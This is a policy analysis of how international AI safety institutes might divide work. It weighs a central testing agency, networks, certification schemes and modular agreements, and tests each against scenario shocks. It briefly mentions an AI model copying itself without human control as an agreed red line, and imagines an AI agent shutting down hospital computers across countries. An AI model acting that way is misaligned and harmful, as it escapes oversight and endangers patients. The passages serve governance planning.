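The case for a single centre is strongest for testing methods. If ten institutes each write their own manual and software, they duplicate much of the work and then struggle to compare their results. Most of this material is not secret. Adan and colleagues list four things that institutes could share at very low risk: lessons from setting themselves up, standards for evaluation, testing software, and definitions of an incident. They expect institutes to be more protective of a model's architectural details and the best techniques for eliciting its capabilities, since both could help someone build a stronger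 system. Methods for testing national security risks might have to stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

Tests of unreleased models belong mostly with national institutes, because developers give access to governments that can put pressure on them and keep their secrets. Whether those institutes should share their results is harder to decide. Institutes without access would learn what the newest models can do, but a developer may refuse a voluntary test if it knows that ten governments will read the report. One compromise would be to share the conclusion, for instance that a model can break into a certain type of system, but not the working attack.

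Incident reporting needs both national and international levels. Only national law can force a company to report, but the reports are more useful in one place, where analysts can notice the same failure in several countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) cites OECD data showing about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase presumably reflects greater press attention, and analysts using a central registry could not tell how much unless its members agreed on what to count. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, summarise a discussion in which participants wanted common terms for near misses and actual failures, and clarity on whether firms that build on someone else's model must report too.

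Standards are harder to divide. A central body can decide how to measure whether a model helps with hacking, but how much help is acceptable is a political judgement, which Adan and colleagues would leave outside the Network. A participant in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues made a similar distinction. Computer systems must be interoperable to exchange information, but national laws only need to be compatible, which leaves room for different policies. People who confuse these requirements may present a political choice as a technical necessity.

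Enforcement should stay national, because governments have the courts, police and customs officers. A central body can at most judge whether governments are enforcing the rules.

### Ostrom and polycentric governance

The theory behind many hybrids comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She called governance polycentric when it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent but adjust to one another, and in 2010 she applied the idea to climate change. Cihon and colleagues report two of the arguments for polycentric governance. Efforts at different levels can start to have an effect before there is a global agreement, and people can try different policies side by side and learn which ones work.

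Some scholars trust the "invisible hand of a market of institutions" to distribute tasks well. Cihon and colleagues are unsure that this would happen in AI, where a few great powers can act almost like the only customers in such a market, and computing power and expertise are highly concentrated. Scattered trade agreements did eventually merge into the World Trade Organization, but that took decades.

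Polycentric governance also needs centres that can each do useful work alone. Kenya's institute can test how publicly released models behave in Kiswahili, and may do so better than an American team, but it has no access to unreleased American models. Ostrom's theory therefore supports spreading research on methods and tests of released models among several centres, but it is of little use for the unreleased models that worry governments most.

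### Tiers of membership

Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of participation in the Network. Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, and in return they would contribute to running it and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and receive some of the shared material but would not vote. Observers, which could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, would advise on particular projects.

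Much of the cooperation would take place in the working groups. Standing groups would handle permanent subjects such as monitoring incidents. Project groups would have a fixed end date and a specific product, such as a single evaluation, which makes them a low-commitment way to try out a partner whose reliability is in doubt.

China is the most doubtful partner. Core members could admit its government as an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley Park. They could also invite Chinese institutions as observers. Adan and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed a widely used evaluation platform, and CAICT, an industry ministry think tank that runs its own evaluations. Inviting institutions looks more realistic than admitting the government, because a laboratory can attend a workshop without either government making a concession.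 Now that Beijing hosts WAICO, it would hardly accept a junior seat in a network where the United States has a vote.

Tiers also give an unhappy government an option between full participation and leaving. It could give up its vote and its duties but keep its technical staff in the working groups, which is roughly how the United States behaved after it stopped chairing the Network. But the proposal has no rule for demotion, and the other members would find it awkward to tell the United States that its institute no longer qualified. They could make this easier by tying core status to something they can check, such as whether an institute has published an evaluation in the past year.

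Poorer states could fairly complain that core status goes to countries that can afford an institute. Adan and colleagues think it might be wasteful for every country to found one, and point to regional institutes as an alternative. The EU's AI Office already represents 27 countries, and the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could set up a similar body. Each organisation's members would then have a vote, but they would have to share it.

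### Specialisation and mutual recognition

Institutes could save money by specialising. The Future Society suggests in *Safer together* that some might concentrate on incident response and others on technical evaluation, so that they compete less for the same few experts. They could also practise mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test results instead of running its own tests. A model that Japan's institute had tested would gain credibility across the Network, and its developer would avoid up to nine further tests.

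Before adopting mutual recognition, members would have to agree on terms, benchmarks and procedures for checking whether a model meets a standard. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called these the building blocks of mutual recognition. Members would then need to be satisfied that each institute was competent. After that, one institute would test a model and report its findings, the others would accept them unless they had a specific reason for doubt, and each government would decide how to respond. Singapore's national scheme, which matches companies with outside testers, might serve as a template. Demand was strong enough for the scheme to add an accreditation programme for the testers.

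In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) proposes extending recognition to rules that differ in form but do the same job, which he calls functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on human officials who keep the final say over decisions made with AI, while ASEAN requires that citizens know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turbov thinks both approaches let people examine and contest decisions. Functional equivalence may work for consumer protection, but it is riskier for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can know whether two tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons are equivalent until someone has run both on the same models. The Network's joint tests are a good way to check this.

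Mutual recognition of test results could tempt a developer to take its model to the most lenient institute, a commercial version of forum shopping. Members could discourage this by letting any core institute repeat a test, and by agreeing to accept one another's evidence without having to accept the conclusions drawn from it.

Specialisation is more dangerous when politics changes, because the only institute working on a subject may close. Members could assign each subject to two institutes in countries with different politics. Ten institutes covering five subjects this way would run ten programmes, compared with five under complete specialisation and 50 if every institute covered every subject.

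However, adding a second institute does not create a second way to access the models. If only the American institute may test an unreleased American model, every country that recognises its result depends on the White House to let the institute report honestly. Members could agree that recognition lapses when an institute can no longer publish its findings. Under that rule, they would have suspended recognition of CAISI's tests in June 2026. This would have kept them from relying on results that officials might have filtered, but left them with no other results to use.

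### A network of networks

Kerry and colleagues accept much more duplication. They would keep the many existing bodies, connect them better and let ideas spread between them. Their main example starts in 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study AI. The OECD developed the study into principles that 44 countries adopted and the G20 used as the basis for a declaration. After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced models. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they apply it. Nobody had to approve the whole sequence, so no single government could have stopped all of it.

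Kerry and colleagues also cite ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names. An American agency originally appointed its board. When the United States decided to give up its link to ICANN, the organisation adopted new rules that made the board accountable to people and organisations with a stake in the internet. Technical coordination can therefore survive the loss of its most powerful sponsor, although the United States left willingly and the work did not depend on anyone's secret technology.

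Turbov argues that distributed governance survives changes of government better than negotiated agreements do. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. They expected to find rival approaches, but found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and cooperation on security. He reasons that shared problems will keep producing shared priorities even when diplomats quarrel. But policy documents only record what organisations say they want. A priority can stay in a document after the institute that worked on it has lost its budget, so the finding is better evidence that stated priorities will last than that safety testing will continue.

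Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also complained that this duplication makes organisations put effort into reconciling overlapping rules that could go into better safety practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffer most. One remedy is a guide to how the frameworks correspond, which would show a company following the American risk framework what else the G7 code requires. The guide would be cheap to produce and would not require any government to change its laws. It would help poorer states less, because they would still have to send people to many meetings, although regional delegations could share that burden.

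### A regime complex with some management

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also expects many overlapping bodies, but puts more weight on designing them to fit together. It starts with four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and promoting collective security. Governments would choose a suitable membership for each. Nearly every country might take part in assessing the science, for instance, while a few capable states worked on security. They would adapt existing bodies where possible and begin with non-binding agreements, some of which might later become law.

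Climate policy works somewhat like a hybrid model, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and a coalition of cities. The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a cautionary example, because disagreement among the major powers left cyberspace governance extremely fragmented.

More international bodies give governments more opportunities for forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues describe four forms of it: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, and setting several against each other. When the UN's trade and development body tried to deal with intellectual property, rich countries resisted and pushed the issue towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most of the successful examples, but weaker groups can use the tactic too. Campaigners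 who wanted to ban landmines gave up on a slow UN forum and got a separate treaty.

Forum shopping can be useful in a political crisis, because work that one government has blocked in the G7 may continue at the OECD. But governments could also use it to move testing to a body that never finds anything wrong. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset, which would help if the principles were specific. For example, a rule that evaluators must publish their methods could apply in every body that handles tests.

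A regime complex also has nobody in charge, so gaps can persist. The China-based World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the United Nations. Its report, led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, presents this as a remedy for fragmentation. The UN has the widest membership, but its members have been reluctant to let it coordinate. Kerry and colleagues report that the General Assembly did not support a proposed fund for poorer countries, which the UN secretariat would have managed, and that the UN's 2024 digital agreement sidestepped a proposal for a new body to coordinate standards.

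Cihon and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which the OECD or a UN coordinating board could regularly check whether the various bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies are working together, and whether anyone is dealing with new problems. It could survey experts and use software to search the texts for contradictions. It could make gaps hard to ignore but could not order anyone to fill them, and governments would not have to give up any authority.

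### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Monitoring will not persuade a state that refuses to regulate its developers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. They model it on the international bodies that deal with civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would work as follows:

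1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each state passes laws that meet the standards, and its own regulator supervises its companies.
3. The organisation checks each state's laws and enforcement, and certifies the states that pass.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and may also stop selling those countries advanced chips.
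5. Other states raise their standards and apply for certification so that they can keep trading.

National regulators would deal with developers, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. A poorer state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building a complete regulator of its own. Trager, Kreps and Harack think, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could be enough to start the scheme.

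Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its law before it can be certified. States would then have to act together to stop enforcing the rules, whereas they normally have to act together to enforce them. He adds that the scheme does not require a treaty, which would be an advantage in the United States, where the Senate can block one.

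Certification would protect safety rules from a change of government better than a network can, because repealing a law usually takes a vote in parliament. Companies that sell abroad would also have a reason to lobby against losing their country's certificate. Lall thinks allies of this kind protect international organisations.

Like other trade penalties, the import ban would be hard to use against the United States, because many companies elsewhere depend on American AI. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which models had helped make a product. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that states may have little incentive to adopt common standards while they disagree about the risks, and that reliable standards are hard to write when AI is advancing quickly. Certification would therefore work best if the United States helped found it, which looks unlikely while its government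 rejects global governance of AI.

A group that includes Chinese and Western scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, supports a similar division of labour. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the recommendations the group agreed in Venice. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without human control. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited tests. Developers of more capable models would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the probability of harm is low. An international body would bring national authorities together and ensure that each adopted basic measures such as registering models. It could later check how well they enforced the rules, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The scientists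 were not speaking for their governments, but their agreement suggests that rivalry between those governments does not make a hybrid technically unworkable.

### Agreements that states join one at a time

Governments could also divide a large treaty into several small ones. Cihon and colleagues discuss this as a critical-mass approach to military AI, with separate agreements on testing standards, liability and limits on use. Powerful states could ratify one or two at first, and the other agreements could follow once enough states were ready.

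The institutes might have separate agreements on testing methods, incident reports, recognising results and testing before release. Each would need a different critical mass of members. A registry of incidents becomes useful once a few dozen countries report to it. An agreement on testing before release could work with two or three members, but one would have to be the United States.

Dividing governance among separate agreements limits the damage from a political quarrel, because a government can leave one agreement and stay in the rest. But negotiators lose the chance to trade one concession for another. A state might accept tests of its models to receive early warnings about other countries' models if both came in one package. If they were separate, it would take the warnings and decline the tests. Founders could link the most closely related duties, for example by letting only the states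 that report incidents see other states' reports. Every link gives states another reason to accept unwelcome duties, but also increases what they lose by leaving.

### Three arrangements under three shocks

No government has tried a central testing agency or a full hybrid, so what follows is a set of reasoned scenarios, not findings. They compare three arrangements:

- The loose network is the present one, with ten institutes, a British coordinator and no common budget.
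- The central agency is a treaty body with its own evaluators, compulsory dues, decisions by two-thirds majority and a legal right to test models before release. The United States and China both belong to it, which is a generous assumption.
- The hybrid has a permanent office with about 60 staff and dues that members fix for several years at a time. The office maintains the testing methods and an incident registry. National institutes test unreleased models, with two institutes for each subject, and recognise one another's results. The registry has its own agreement, which China has joined, and enforcement stays national.

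| Shock | Arrangement | Loses | Keeps | Can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading member cuts its institute's budget | Loose network | That institute's tests, and its coordinator if the member is Britain | Published methods and the other institutes | A new coordinator |
| | Central agency | Possibly some dues | Its evaluators and right to test | Staff who leave the institute |
| | Hybrid | Some tests before release | Methods, registry and a second institute on each subject | Staff who leave the institute, within its budget |
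| The United States and China break off talks | Loose network | The chance to involve Chinese laboratories | Almost all its present work | Closer work among its members |
| | Central agency | Access to American models, Chinese models or both | Staff, methods and tests of other models | Very little |
| | Hybrid | Prompt and frank reports between the two | National tests, methods and other states' reports | A third country that relays warnings |
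| A serious cross-border incident | Loose network | Time, while members agree on what to do | Contacts among technical staff | Joint tests and voluntary protocols |
| | Central agency | Public trust, if it had passed the model | Its legal powers and evaluators | New powers, if members ratify them |
| | Hybrid | Time, if the developer's government is uncooperative | Its registry and national powers to act | A further agreement among willing states |

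If the British government halved its institute's budget, the loose network would lose much of its best-funded institute's capacity and might lose its coordinator too. Another member could take over the coordination, as Britain did in 2025, but the handover would take time and money. The other institutes could continue to use the methods the Network has already published.

The central agency would be little affected, because the work would already have moved there. Britain would still owe its dues and might pay late, but the agency could manage for a while on the other members' money. In the hybrid model, the office would carry on and a second institute would cover each subject the British institute had handled. However, some pre-release tests would stop, because the British institute's agreements with developers belong to it alone.

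A cut to the American institute's budget would do more harm to the network and the hybrid, because their members would have no other access to most unreleased American models. The central agency would keep its right to test those models for as long as Washington respected the treaty, and a government that only wanted to save money might well respect it. The central agency would therefore cope best with a budget cut made out of indifference rather than hostility.

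The result reverses if the United States and China break off talks. The loose network would lose little, since China does not belong to it. Its members would probably drop any plans to invite Chinese laboratories, but they would continue their work on tests and manuals.

The central agency would suffer most. Each of the two governments might suspect the agency's evaluators of passing secrets to the other and refuse to let them in. The other members could outvote both governments but could not force them to open their data centres. The agency would still have a large staff and could test other models, but not the ones it was mainly created to test.

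The hybrid's national tests would continue, because neither the United States nor China had relied on the other for them. Its registry would suffer more. Both countries might still file reports, but probably late and without anything embarrassing. A country on good terms with both, such as Singapore, could pass on urgent warnings if the direct channel between Washington and Beijing had also closed. The greater danger is that the United States tells its partners to leave any agreement that includes China. Keeping the registry in a separate agreement would at least stop such a dispute from spreading to the testing methods.

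The last shock is an incident that makes governments want more cooperation. Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospital computers in several countries. The loose network's technical staff could talk within hours and might start a joint test within weeks, but they could not make the developer hand over its records or switch off the agent. *Safer together* recommends that institutes agree in advance on how to share data, run joint evaluations and communicate in an emergency. These protocols would save time but would not give anyone the authority to act.

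If the central agency's treaty covered the incident, the agency could demand the records, send its own evaluators and publish one authoritative account. Otherwise, members would have to amend the treaty, and ratification could take years. The agency might also have tested the model and found it safe, in which case it would be defending its own judgement just when governments needed its advice.

In the hybrid, the registry would warn every member, and the institute in the developer's country would lead the investigation with a deputy from another country. National regulators could order companies to disconnect the agent wherever the law allowed, without waiting for an international vote. But the investigators would need the developer's government to give them access to the records. If it refused, the hybrid would have no more authority than the loose network, and other governments could only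 threaten to close their markets.

The hybrid would have an advantage in the following months because willing states could add an agreement on compulsory incident reports, or make access to their markets depend on testing, without renegotiating the rest of the system. Ministers' alarm might soon fade, but the hybrid's permanent office could draft agreements in quieter years so that they would be ready to sign before it did.
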